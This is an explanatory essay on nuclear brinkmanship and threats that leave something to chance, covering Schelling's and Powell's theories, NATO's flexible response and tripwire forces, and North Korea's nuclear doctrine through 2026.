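# Brinkmanship and threats that leave something to chance in nuclear strategy since the 1960s

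## How can a threat of nuclear war be believed if carrying it out would be suicidal?

Brinkmanship, in nuclear strategy, means deliberately creating a shared risk of war, which neither side fully controls, to make the other side give way. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its standard form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), during a run of crises over Berlin. He later used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate it. The idea centers on what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance. The side making such a threat does not fully control whether it is carried out, so war may follow even if nobody chooses it. The idea remains a standard account of how states with large nuclear arsenals can still coerce one another.

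Schelling was trying to explain how a leader could make a suicidal threat believable. In the 1950s strategists began to expect that the United States and the Soviet Union would each have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and still retaliate. Neither government could then save its cities by striking first, and each could do the other far more harm than the other could gain from a war. Because both sides would have this leverage, Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why the two forces would not simply cancel out. A leader who threatens an all-out strike is threatening to bring about his own country's destruction, so an adversary who thinks him sane will expect him to back down.

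A nuclear threat is harder to believe when it is meant to protect an ally. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack has little left to save by holding back, so its threat to retaliate is fairly easy to believe. Extended deterrence, which means deterring an attack on an ally, requires a government to risk its own cities over another country's territory, possibly while those cities are still untouched. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that a decision leading to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". If leaders think this way, allies and adversaries have reason to doubt that they would retaliate on an ally's behalf.

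### Leaving the decision partly to chance

The usual way to make a doubtful threat believable is to arrange matters so that the threatener would have to act. Schelling accepted this as a general rule. A government that says only that it may retaliate admits that it still has a choice. Its threat sounds like a bluff because the target can work out which choice it will prefer when the time comes.

A threat of suicidal war can be believed if the final decision does not rest entirely with the threatener. If the threatener says, "We may or may not, and even we can't be sure," the target can no longer dismiss the danger by pointing out that the threatener would rather live. War might start through a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer's panic, or a misreading of the other side's intentions. It might also result from ordinary disorder in government. Schelling observed that a decision in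 a crisis can depend on who happens to be in the room and whether the relevant staff study is finished.

Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward a chasm. People often picture it instead as a cliff edge, where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. In Schelling's version, two climbers are roped together on the slope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move further down, onto ground where he may slip despite his best efforts and pull the other after him. Neither knows exactly how much danger each step adds.

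He also used the example of two people in a rowboat. If a passenger threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless his companion rows, the companion will not believe him. But if the passenger starts rocking the boat, the companion has reason to worry, because it may tip over even if the passenger doesn't want it to.

A government has to raise the risk of war through actions that leave both sides less sure they can control the conflict, such as bringing in new weapons, widening the area of fighting or taking on a headstrong ally. It cannot raise the risk by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. Schelling thought irreversible moves worked best, because then only the adversary's withdrawal can reduce the danger. If the move can be reversed, the adversary may hold out and hope that the threatener backs down. He thought Western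 troops in Europe worked in a similar way, by raising the odds of a larger war even where they could not win a small one.

Small risks of war are particularly useful for compellence, which means using a threat to make an adversary do or stop something, rather than to deter it from starting. Deterrence can be passive. A driver who parks across a road, for example, leaves the oncoming driver to decide whether there will be a collision. Compellence usually requires the threatener to start something and keep it going until the adversary complies. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott note in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that scholars widely regard compellence as harder than deterrence. A government can create a small risk of all-out war and sustain it until the adversary complies, but it cannot usefully start the war itself and wait for compliance.

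Schelling imagined a European country with a modest nuclear force that wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. A threat to devastate the Soviet Union would fail, so the country instead sends one nuclear-armed missile a day over Soviet territory, with a random device that may set off the warhead. Moscow now faces a daily chance of a war that neither country wants, and can end it by withdrawing. Schelling meant this as an analogy for less bizarre actions, all of which are limited because the risk accumulates and the threatener shares it. A risk of 1 percent a week comes to about 5 percent over five weeks and about 41 percent over a year. The target must therefore be able to comply quickly, and the risk must be small enough for the threatener to tolerate in the meantime.

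### How much risk a state will bear

Resolve is how much risk of disaster a state will run before it gives way. Powell turned this into a formula. Assume that the rival yields if the state stands firm and no disaster occurs, and let p be the probability of disaster. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p) × (value of winning) + p × (value of disaster). The state should stand firm as long as this is at least as good as conceding. Solving for p gives its risk ceiling, the highest probability of disaster at which standing firm is still the better choice:

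p* = (value of winning − value of conceding) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

Suppose winning is worth 0 and disaster −1,000. A low-stakes state that would lose 10 by conceding will accept at most a 10/1,000, or 1 percent, risk of disaster to avoid conceding. A high-stakes state that would lose 50 will accept up to 5 percent. If both face a 2 percent risk, standing firm carries an expected loss of 20 for each. That is more than the low-stakes state would lose by conceding, so it gives way, but less than the high-stakes state would lose, so it holds on.

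The credibility problem can be solved when the high-stakes state threatens the low-stakes state. The threatener would accept a 2 percent risk of war, so the target can believe that it will create one, and the target would not accept that risk. A threat of certain war is a 100 percent risk, far above both states' ceilings, so the target knows that the threatener would concede rather than carry it out. In the example, a useful threat has to carry a risk between 1 and 5 percent. Extended deterrence tends to lower the top of that range, because losing an ally usually harms a state less than losing its own territory, so it will accept less risk.

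The risk worth running is lower than the ceiling when the rival may not yield. If the high-stakes state thinks there is an even chance that its rival will give way, and plans to concede if it doesn't, the most risk worth running drops from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. The gap is wider in Powell's fuller model. In one of his examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's ceiling is 10 percent or less, and a state whose own ceiling is 10 percent ends up running a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

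That model also explains why crises happen. If both states know which of them will accept more risk, the less resolute one concedes at the start, because holding out would add danger without preventing defeat. Crises arise when the balance of resolve is unclear and each side thinks the other may quit first. Powell compares the contest to an auction in which both bidders pay the losing bid, since both states are exposed to the rising risk until one drops out. He complains that scholars have cited leaders' caution in real crises as evidence against brinkmanship, even though the model implies that leaders will be reluctant to raise the risk and even more reluctant to back down.

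### Where the chance comes from

Scholars disagree about what produces the risk that the formula takes as given. In 1985 Powell separated two models of nuclear coercion. In the risk model, which is Schelling's, escalation is partly uncontrolled, and states press each other by letting the danger grow. In the punishment model, leaders stay in control. One side inflicts limited nuclear damage and threatens more, and the other decides whether the stakes justify enduring it. Powell then doubted that uncontrolled risk could have much effect between rational leaders with secure forces. Someone would eventually have to make the irrational decision to launch everything, and if no one would, chance would play no part. By 2003 he was relying on the risk of events getting out of hand. He acknowledged that Schelling had not shown systematically that they could, and credited later research on accidents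 and on the command of nuclear forces with filling much of that gap.

Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders never have to lose the choice of whether to use nuclear weapons. After an accident, even one involving a nuclear weapon, somebody must still decide whether to respond with them. They redraw Schelling's slope as a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps hurt, but able to decide whether to climb back up. The danger persists because people under extreme stress decide unpredictably. In their account, chance enters through accidents, imperfect self-control and imperfect control of others. A leader may panic or act on a false alarm. A subordinate may act without orders or use pre-delegation, authority granted in advance to launch nuclear weapons under stated conditions. In a limited war, the adversary also makes choices.

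Pauly and McDermott disagree with Schelling less than they suggest. He had already listed panic, misjudgment and delegated authority among the sources of chance, and he wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Pauly and McDermott add an account of how a leader who holds full authority over the weapons can still be a source of risk. This makes brinkmanship harder to identify from outside, because if a leader's temper is enough, a government could frighten its adversary without visibly giving up any control.

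Governments also choose how much conventional force to use, and using more tends to increase both the pressure on an adversary and the risk of nuclear war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls this the power-risk trade-off and argues that limited conventional operations can help a state manage it. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) added the trade-off to brinkmanship theory, in which military strength had previously played almost no part. Powell found that a challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favor the defender. When each addition of force raises nuclear risk more sharply, highly violent conflict becomes less likely and lower-level conflict more likely, a pattern strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

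Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, instead assumes that nuclear danger builds up the longer a war lasts. Evenly matched armies fight longest, so their wars are the most dangerous. Fear of escalation can then lead a state to use more force to end a war quickly, which is how Schram interprets the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. The model also raises again the problem of defending allies, because nuclear risk makes a war worse for the defender as well as the attacker. A defender may therefore need larger conventional forces before it would really be willing to fight.

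Historians have raised a more basic objection to the thinking about inadvertent escalation, which results from accident, misreading or loss of control rather than a decision to escalate. Much of that thinking relies on July 1914, when military plans supposedly dragged Europe into a war its leaders had not chosen. Trachtenberg, in *History Teaches*, writes that the evidence does not support this interpretation. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on the article of that name, quote his earlier finding that there had been "only an abdication of control", in which the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace and let events take their course. Hymans and colleagues also note that other scholars dispute this interpretation. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, sides with the view that the First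 World War began through deliberate choices, and questions the theories of deterrence and bargaining that assume wars can start without a deliberate choice. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) adds that leaders often hold back after an incident, as American officials did when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane over Cuba in 1962.

The objection weakens any claim that governments routinely lose control of crises. It is less effective against brinkmanship, which needs only a small risk. If fifty crises each carried a 1 percent chance of war, there would be about a 60 percent chance that all of them ended peacefully, so the absence of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence that there was no danger. Coercion also depends on what leaders believe. Powell cites Trachtenberg's own study of the Cuban crisis, which found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded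 decision by either side. But what officials believed in one crisis does not establish that such threats generally work. Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the roundtable, suggests that these threats may produce neither leverage nor escalation.

### Three tests

Whether a particular episode fits Schelling's theory, and whether the threat worked, comes down to three questions.

1. Did the sender give up control? Words are not enough. Better evidence would be pre-delegation, forces operating close enough to the enemy for an accident to matter, or a commitment that the sender could not easily reverse.
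2. Did the target see the risk rise? A danger that the target misses, or dismisses as theater, puts no pressure on it. Private deliberations and changes in military readiness are more telling than public expressions of alarm, which may serve other purposes.
3. Did the target change its behavior? It might have conceded or held back for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk, so the timing and the available alternatives matter. Deterrence is especially hard to judge here, because its success consists of an attack that never comes.

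## Did NATO's flexible response and tripwire forces work by leaving escalation to chance?

In the 1950s NATO planned to answer any major Soviet attack on Western Europe with massive retaliation, an early and very large nuclear strike. The threat became harder to believe as Soviet weapons became able to reach American cities. West Berlin was the most difficult case, because East Germany surrounded it and NATO could not defend it with troops. *Threading the Needle*, by Tyler Bowen, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, quotes an American planning document from before the 1958 Berlin crisis. Under that plan, if Soviet forces resisted American units trying to reach the city, Washington would send no more units and would resort to general war. In October 1962 President Kennedy told his military chiefs that a Soviet seizure of Berlin would leave him no option but to fire nuclear weapons,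 "which is a hell of an alternative".

The Kennedy administration wanted options short of all-out war for responding to an attack, other than surrender, and it pressed its allies to build up their conventional forces. France resisted this change in strategy until it left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. In December 1967 the other members' defense ministers adopted flexible response, which allowed NATO to respond with conventional forces, limited nuclear strikes or all-out nuclear war.

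### What NATO adopted

NATO set out flexible response in MC 14/3 (1968), which gave the alliance three kinds of military response to use alone or together.

Direct defense meant defeating an attack at the level of violence the enemy had chosen, by physically stopping him from taking what he wanted. It could include nuclear weapons if political leaders authorized them. An attacker who failed would have to either give up or be the one to escalate.

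Deliberate escalation was for attacks that direct defense could not hold. Its aim was to weaken the enemy's will to continue, by raising his costs and making nuclear use look more and more imminent. NATO listed five example steps, from which leaders could select:

1. Widen or intensify the conventional fighting, for instance by opening another front or acting at sea.
2. Use nuclear weapons meant for defense and denial.
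3. Use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration.
4. Carry out selective nuclear strikes on interdiction targets, such as supply routes.
5. Carry out selective nuclear strikes on other military targets.

General nuclear response meant massive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, on other military targets and, as required, on cities and industry. NATO regarded it as the reply to a major Soviet nuclear attack and as the ultimate deterrent to everything else.

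The compromise left open how long NATO should fight before turning to nuclear weapons. American officials tended to read it as a case for conventional forces that could hold out for a long time, delaying any nuclear decision that would endanger American cities. Many European officials, especially in West Germany, feared that a long conventional war would wreck their countries while leaving the American and Soviet homelands untouched. They wanted the nuclear threat to come early, and valued limited nuclear use as a step that could bring in the American strategic arsenal.

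Both sides could find support in MC 14/3. It made countering an attack without escalating NATO's first objective, but it also called the threat of escalation the main deterrent to anything short of a full nuclear attack. NATO's *Measures to Implement the Strategic Concept* (1969) left the matter open, because how long the alliance could resist a large conventional attack without nuclear weapons would depend on where the attack came, how heavy it was, and the condition of NATO's forces.

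### Choice and chance in the strategy

MC 14/3 is mostly a plan for keeping control. NATO described deliberate escalation as "deliberately raising but where possible controlling" the scope and intensity of combat. It expected governments to have time to consult before using nuclear weapons, unless the enemy had already used them. The plan is closer to Powell's punishment model, in which leaders decide on each step, than to Schelling's slope.

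NATO also wanted a potential attacker to be unable to predict its specific reply, and to conclude that any attack carried an unacceptable risk. A government can keep an enemy guessing by hiding its plans, without giving up control over what it does. But NATO's reply was probably uncertain even to its own members, because more than a dozen governments would have been consulting one another during an attack, and none could be sure beforehand what the others would accept.

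Chance in Schelling's sense came mainly from the fighting. NATO accepted that hostilities could begin through accident or miscalculation and then grow. In 1969 it added that after the first use of nuclear weapons a conflict "may be very difficult to control". Many of its conventional units had tactical nuclear weapons in support, and for flexibility it wanted forces that could switch rapidly between conventional and nuclear roles. A Soviet commander watching such a unit move might not have known which role it was preparing for. NATO therefore gave up some control over escalation, but it treated this more as a danger of war than as a deliberate tactic.

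It is harder to establish that Moscow saw the risk. NATO wrote that Warsaw Pact leaders were convinced that even a small engagement carried "the inherent risk of escalation to general nuclear war", but this was a Western estimate of Soviet thinking. The Berlin crisis of 1961, six years before NATO adopted flexible response, provides better evidence. As Bowen recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in April that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over the status of West Berlin. In July Kennedy publicly pledged to stand by the city. By August Khrushchev was telling Warsaw Pact leaders, "War is possible. They can unleash it." He dropped his ultimatum and settled for building the Berlin Wall.

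Khrushchev saw the danger rise and changed his behavior, but he described a war that the Americans might unleash, which sounds more like a decision than an accident. He was also badly outgunned, with only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles. By 1967 the Soviet arsenal was much larger, which made a deliberate American nuclear threat harder to believe.

The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member, but that is weak evidence that flexible response in particular worked. MC 14/3 recorded that Soviet leaders had in recent years followed "a more cautious line" in Europe, so they had become cautious before NATO changed its strategy.

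### Schelling's series of wires

American troops in Europe also served as a tripwire force, a deployment too small to stop an invasion but meant to ensure that an attack on it would bring in its home country. Schelling discussed the ordinary tripwire in *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. The tripwire was meant to convince the Russians that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether or not they thought Washington wanted to be involved. An ordinary tripwire sets off all-out war if it works and does nothing if it fails. A leader who has misjudged the enemy must then go through with the war or lose his credibility.

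Schelling proposed thinking of the troops as a graduated series of wires, each tied to a chance mechanism. The daily probability of general war rises as the attacker moves from one wire to the next, so the attacker faces this growing risk as well as losses in the local fighting. If the United States threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy attacks anyway, the United States still has nineteen-to-one odds of escaping that war, and the enemy can reduce the danger by withdrawing. Schelling concluded that the side losing a limited war may not want to do everything possible to keep it limited, because that side needs some risk of a larger war to remain.

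In 1966 he described the American garrison in West Berlin more like an ordinary tripwire, writing that the soldiers could die in a way that guaranteed "that the action cannot stop there". The two accounts are compatible if the soldiers' deaths bring the United States into the war and chance determines how far the war then goes. The nuclear risk facing an attacker is the probability that the United States joins the war, multiplied by the probability that such a war turns nuclear. If the attacker puts these at 50 percent and 4 percent, the risk is 2 percent. A tripwire that made American entry certain would double it to 4 percent.

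### Do small forces deter attacks?

Korea is the best-documented failure. In March 1949 North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000 and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, partly because of the Americans. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 but insisted that it be too fast for the Americans to react, and North Korea attacked in June.

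Stalin wanted a fait accompli, a conquest completed before help could arrive, and a force that guarantees only a late response does little to discourage one. He went on worrying about American intervention even after a speech in January 1950 in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. This counts against the argument of some historians that the speech made Stalin doubt the United States would fight at all. The troop withdrawal was still not the only change, since the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Communists had won the Chinese civil war soon afterward.

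Britain had no garrison in Belgium in 1914. Germany planned to cross the country quickly, defeat France and then turn on Russia. The Belgian chief of staff thought the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000 when the Germans arrived. German generals largely expected Britain to enter the war, but went ahead because they thought its army would arrive too late. A token British force in Belgium would only have confirmed that Britain would fight, whereas a large one might have deterred the attack by threatening the German timetable, although nobody can test that claim.

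These cases are good evidence that a tripwire can fail against an attacker who expects a quick victory, but much weaker evidence against Schelling's series of wires. Nuclear weapons did not exist in 1914, and in 1950 only the United States had a large stock of them, so neither attacker was weighing the mutual nuclear danger Schelling had in mind.

West Berlin is the usual example of a tripwire force that worked. As many as 12,000 Western troops were stationed in a city they could not have defended, and no attack came. Soviet records opened since then contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev intended to invade, so the garrison may have had nothing to deter. But the records might look the same if the garrison did deter an invasion, because leaders may never discuss an option that a garrison has already made unattractive.

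The ordinary tripwire also depends on the assumption that soldiers' deaths will push their country into war. American leaders have not always reacted this way. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut after the losses of 1983 and from Mogadishu after those of 1993.

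The political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested part of the assumption in a survey experiment described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied 15 features in each. The presence of American troops in the attacked country had a small effect on support for intervening.

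| Difference between scenarios | Approximate change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present, rather than none | +3 percentage points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present, rather than none | +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | +5 points |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | +5 points |
| Success unlikely, rather than almost certain | −15 points |
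| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, rather than several hundred | −17 points |

Ward and Musgrave had South Korea in mind, where the United States had about 28,000 troops in 2021. Analysts disagree about whether those troops could change the course of a battle or serve mainly as a tripwire. If they are mainly a tripwire, the survey is discouraging, because heavy expected casualties reduced support by far more than the presence of troops increased it, and most people expect a new Korean war to be very bloody.

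In the 2018 scenarios, troops might be drawn into the fighting but had not yet been attacked. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), by Musgrave and Ward, covers two experiments on attacks against American forces overseas. Such attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and a desire for revenge explained the increase better than concern for the country's reputation. Musgrave and Ward published a related article, "The Tripwire Effect", in *Foreign Policy Analysis* in 2023. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has used their research to argue that American reliance on tripwires is misguided.

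Public support is not the same as the probability that a president will go to war, but if troops raised the probability of American entry by only 3 points, the nuclear risk in the earlier example would rise from 2 percent to 2.12 percent, well short of 4 percent. The surveys also don't account for the timing of the fighting, which matters for Schelling's version. Troops in the path of an invasion would be fighting from the first hours, before the public had formed a view, and the danger of an accident or a misreading would begin then.

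*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that under certain conditions even a small deployment commits the defender to fight, because an attack on it would provoke a nationalist reaction that should occur in any country. The argument doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. If it is right, a tripwire can deter by making a conventional war nearly certain after an attack, with little left to chance. The survey results count against a strong version of this theory, at least for Americans, although people may react less fiercely to a questionnaire than to real deaths.

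### Would stronger conventional forces do better?

Schram finds that nuclear danger can increase a defender's need for conventional forces, which poses a problem for the European reading of flexible response. An alliance that keeps its armies small to threaten earlier nuclear use could make its whole commitment less believable. A conventional build-up is also risky if it brings the two sides closer to an even match, the most dangerous balance in Schram's model.

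Bowen argues that limited conventional force can coerce a nuclear rival if two conditions hold. The state making the threat needs a strong second-strike force and an operation that can succeed within limits on geography, targets, scale and time. Its rival must then choose between conceding and a dangerous escalation. Bowen identified 13 coercive demands between nuclear powers that relied at least partly on a threat of this kind. Five succeeded, and both conditions were present in all five. Two of the other eight come from the unfinished war in Ukraine.

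He compares two confrontations between India and Pakistan. In 1999 Indian forces drove Pakistani troops from mountain posts near Kargil without crossing the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan agreed to withdraw the rest. In 2001 and 2002 India mobilized more than 500,000 troops but had no quick, limited operation available. Pakistan made some promises about militants but never extradited the 20 people India had demanded.

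Bowen has only thirteen cases, and he had to judge for himself whether each challenger had a suitable operation. He counts Cuba as a success, although the option there was only "somewhat limited" and frightened Kennedy. His theory also still depends on shared risk, because the loser concedes for fear that fighting on might lead to nuclear war. NATO similarly hoped that direct defense would leave an attacker with the burden of escalating. Bowen thinks the necessary conditions are rare and that success may also take luck. His cases concern compellence, whereas NATO was trying to prevent an attack.

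### NATO's eastern flank in 2026

NATO's recent build-up in the east reflects the argument for larger forces more than the argument for tripwires. In 2016 the alliance agreed to place four battlegroups of about 1,200 troops each in Poland and the Baltic states. A RAND Corporation war game that year found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the four battlegroups looked too small to defend the region. NATO now has nine battlegroups along its eastern flank, all within its command structure.

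Some of the forces are growing well beyond battlegroup size. Germany intends to have about 5,000 military and civilian personnel in Lithuania by the end of 2027, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Germany will deploy a full-fledged combat brigade in Lithuania* (2026). NATO's multinational brigade in Latvia planned its largest deployment exercise so far for October and November, with about 3,000 soldiers and 1,000 pieces of equipment, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO brigade to deploy 3,000 troops in eastern Latvia exercise* (2026). In June, NATO assigned a second corps headquarters to the region.

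The aim is deterrence by denial, or convincing an attacker that he cannot achieve his objectives. According to DW, the earlier approach, deterrence by retaliation, suited the Baltic states badly because it implied that Russia might occupy part of their territory first. In the terms of MC 14/3, NATO is strengthening direct defense and relying less on what might happen after a defeat.

Forces near the border also have to survive the opening attack. The Dutch research institute Clingendael (2026) argues that reassuring allies does not by itself produce a military effect. It recommends dispersed systems that are hard to detect and a limited but credible human presence. It also favors ambiguity, partly to hide forces from enemy targeting, whereas the ambiguity in MC 14/3 was meant to hide what NATO would do next. Hiding forces conflicts with using them as a tripwire, because an attacker has to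 know that the troops are there.

American troops remain the most direct link to the American nuclear arsenal, and Washington has kept control over it. Lithuania had hosted more than 1,000 of them in recent years, but just over 100 remained in the summer of 2026 while the United States reviewed its presence in Europe. Two battalions, one heavy and one engineering, were arriving in November, according to Daily Baltic's *Two US Army battalions arrive in Lithuania for new rotation* (2026). A government that can remove most of a tripwire and put it back within a year has not made the irreversible commitment that Schelling preferred. But once fighting began, any troops still there would expose both sides to events that neither fully controlled.

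The American commander of NATO's land forces in Europe promised in June that the United States would stand with its allies in defending the Baltic states (*US will stand with European allies in defence of Baltics*, The Straits Times, 2026). Opinion polls are less reassuring. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in July 2025 that 82 percent of Americans would support using US troops if someone invaded an ally, but only 55 percent would if Russia invaded the Baltic states. In a Latvian poll that year, 43 percent of respondents believed, or tended to believe, that NATO would be willing to fight for their country.

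None of this shows how Russian leaders, whom NATO has to deter, judge the risk. Russia has not invaded a NATO member, as we would expect if deterrence were working. Some NATO officials worry about an attack by 2029, but the Kremlin denies planning one. If that is true, the new forces have not yet prevented an attack.

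## Does North Korea's nuclear signaling create a risk it does not control?

Unlike the American threat to defend NATO, North Korea's nuclear threats mostly concern its own survival, which makes them easier to believe. But the United States and South Korea might destroy its weapons, or kill its leader, Kim Jong Un, before he could order a launch. South Korea openly plans for this under a concept called Kill Chain, in which its forces would hit North Korean missile launchers and command posts with precision weapons. Kim therefore has reason to threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war, while he still has them.

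A larger arsenal makes it much harder for a first strike to destroy every weapon. If an attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others, it would have about a 60 percent chance of destroying all of 10 weapons but less than a 2 percent chance of destroying all of 80. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons for July 2026, with capacity to produce material for another 7 to 18 each year. But even a large arsenal does not guarantee retaliation, because a strike that killed Kim or cut his communications might prevent any of the weapons from being launched.

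### The missile crisis of 2017

Nuclear signals are words, exercises, tests, alerts or deployments meant to change how others judge the risk of nuclear use. North Korea sent many of them in 2017. In July it tested its first two intercontinental missiles. On August 8 President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and within two days North Korea's army announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a bomber base. Kim Jong Un reviewed the plan the following week and said he would watch American behavior a little longer, but he never carried it out.

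Kim fired missiles over Japan in August and September 2017, and between those launches he held his sixth and largest nuclear test. Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy North Korea", and American bombers flew unusually far up North Korea's coast. In late November Kim tested the Hwasong-15, which had the range to reach most American cities, and declared his nuclear force complete. On New Year's Day he boasted of the nuclear button on his desk and offered to discuss sending athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. He and Trump met in Singapore that June.

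Kim gave up little control. He chose when to launch each missile and held the Guam plan for his approval, which is closer to a deliberate threat than to one that leaves something to chance. Some risk was still outside his control, since a missile over Japan could have broken up or looked like an attack. People on the other side could also make mistakes. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii sent a false warning of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it.

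Washington saw the danger rise. Bob Woodward reported in *Rage* (2020) that Defense Secretary James Mattis was worried enough about nuclear war to pray in the National Cathedral. The United States and South Korea postponed their military exercises until after the Olympics, and after the Singapore meeting Trump suspended large exercises, which North Korea had long wanted. But Kim had stopped his tests by then, and South Korea's president was pressing for talks. The main sanctions stayed in place, and a second summit failed in Hanoi in 2019. The danger may have pushed both sides toward negotiation, but it did not win Kim acceptance as a nuclear power.

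### The law of September 2022

North Korea passed a new nuclear law on September 8, 2022. Its law of 2013 had described nuclear weapons as a means of deterring or answering an attack by a nuclear state. The new one lowered the threshold for use, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* lists five conditions, which amount to the following:

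1. An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or seems about to.
2. An enemy attacks the country's leaders or its nuclear command, or seems about to.
3. An enemy makes a deadly attack on important strategic sites, or seems about to.
4. North Korea needs nuclear weapons to keep a war from spreading or to seize the initiative.
5. Some other grave crisis threatens the state's existence and its people's lives.

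North Korea's nuclear law allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, or when it expects one. Davenport (2022) notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that a strike on a strategic site need only be "judged to be on the horizon". In the law, North Korea also promises not to threaten non-nuclear states, but DW reports an exception for any that join a nuclear power in an attack. South Korea, as an American ally, could easily fall under that exception.

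These conditions permit Kim to use nuclear weapons without obliging him to. Under a separate, more strongly worded clause, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the nuclear command system.

This could be a conditional commitment, in which Kim would have decided beforehand that an attack on his command system would bring a nuclear strike, and officers would carry out his order. That is not a threat that leaves something to chance, because an enemy could avoid the strike entirely by not attacking. This interpretation fits the wording best, but the trigger is loose, because the command system only has to be in danger and somebody must judge whether it is. A cyberattack, a broken radio link or a conventional strike on a nearby radar might look like the start of an attempt to kill Kim.

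The clause could also conceal pre-delegation, meaning that officers already have authority to launch if they lose contact with him. This would add chance in Schelling's sense, because an officer cut off from headquarters might mistake a power failure or a false report for the start of a war. The risk would grow during a crisis, as crews moved weapons out of storage and communications became less reliable.

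The law's threat of an automatic response could also be a declaration with no system in place to carry it out. An automatic response requires sensors that can recognize the right kind of attack and a way to send the order to missile crews, and outsiders have seen neither work under wartime conditions. Davenport describes the legislature that passed the law as largely symbolic and doubts that the law would constrain the government later. Even an empty declaration might deter an enemy, who could test it only by attacking.

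### Who could launch if Kim could not?

*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a study on the North Korea website 38 North, compares five ways Kim could arrange nuclear command.

| Model | Who acts if Kim cannot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carry out an order he prepared | The order may not get through, and it allows little flexibility |
| Devolution | A successor he has named | The successor may not retaliate, or may become a rival |
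| Delegation | Commanders manage a strike he has already ordered | He may give the order too late, or hand over control too soon |
| Pre-delegation | Officers, under conditions he set in advance | Officers may launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Officers control short-range weapons, while he keeps the rest | Some units could still launch by mistake |

Central control protects Kim from his own officers but gives an enemy a reason to target him personally. Pre-delegating launch authority makes killing him less useful but raises the risk of an accidental launch. 38 North judged the 2022 law closest to the automatic model, and noted that Kim's frequent replacement of senior commanders suggests he would be reluctant to trust them with the decision. But the law also leaves room for human judgment, because a command body is to assist Kim from decision to execution. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong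 Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda suggests that a senior official might authorize the strike if an enemy killed Kim.

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organization. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats this as North Korea's first mention of delegation and a likely step toward decentralized command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) instead concludes that Article 89 probably makes public an arrangement that has existed for years, and traces that arrangement to the 2022 law. The earlier 38 North study had found nothing in that law about passing launch authority to a successor.

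Under either interpretation, Kim can delegate, and no public evidence shows that he has. Some coverage has made the change sound more drastic. The title of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* places the automatic strike in the constitution, but the text of Article 89 that ISW quotes provides only for delegation. In The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, the historian Andrei Lankov calls the American and Israeli killing of Iranian leaders "the wake-up call". Those killings may help explain the amendment, but North Korea had adopted the automatic clause more than three years earlier.

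### Missiles as signals in 2022 and 2026

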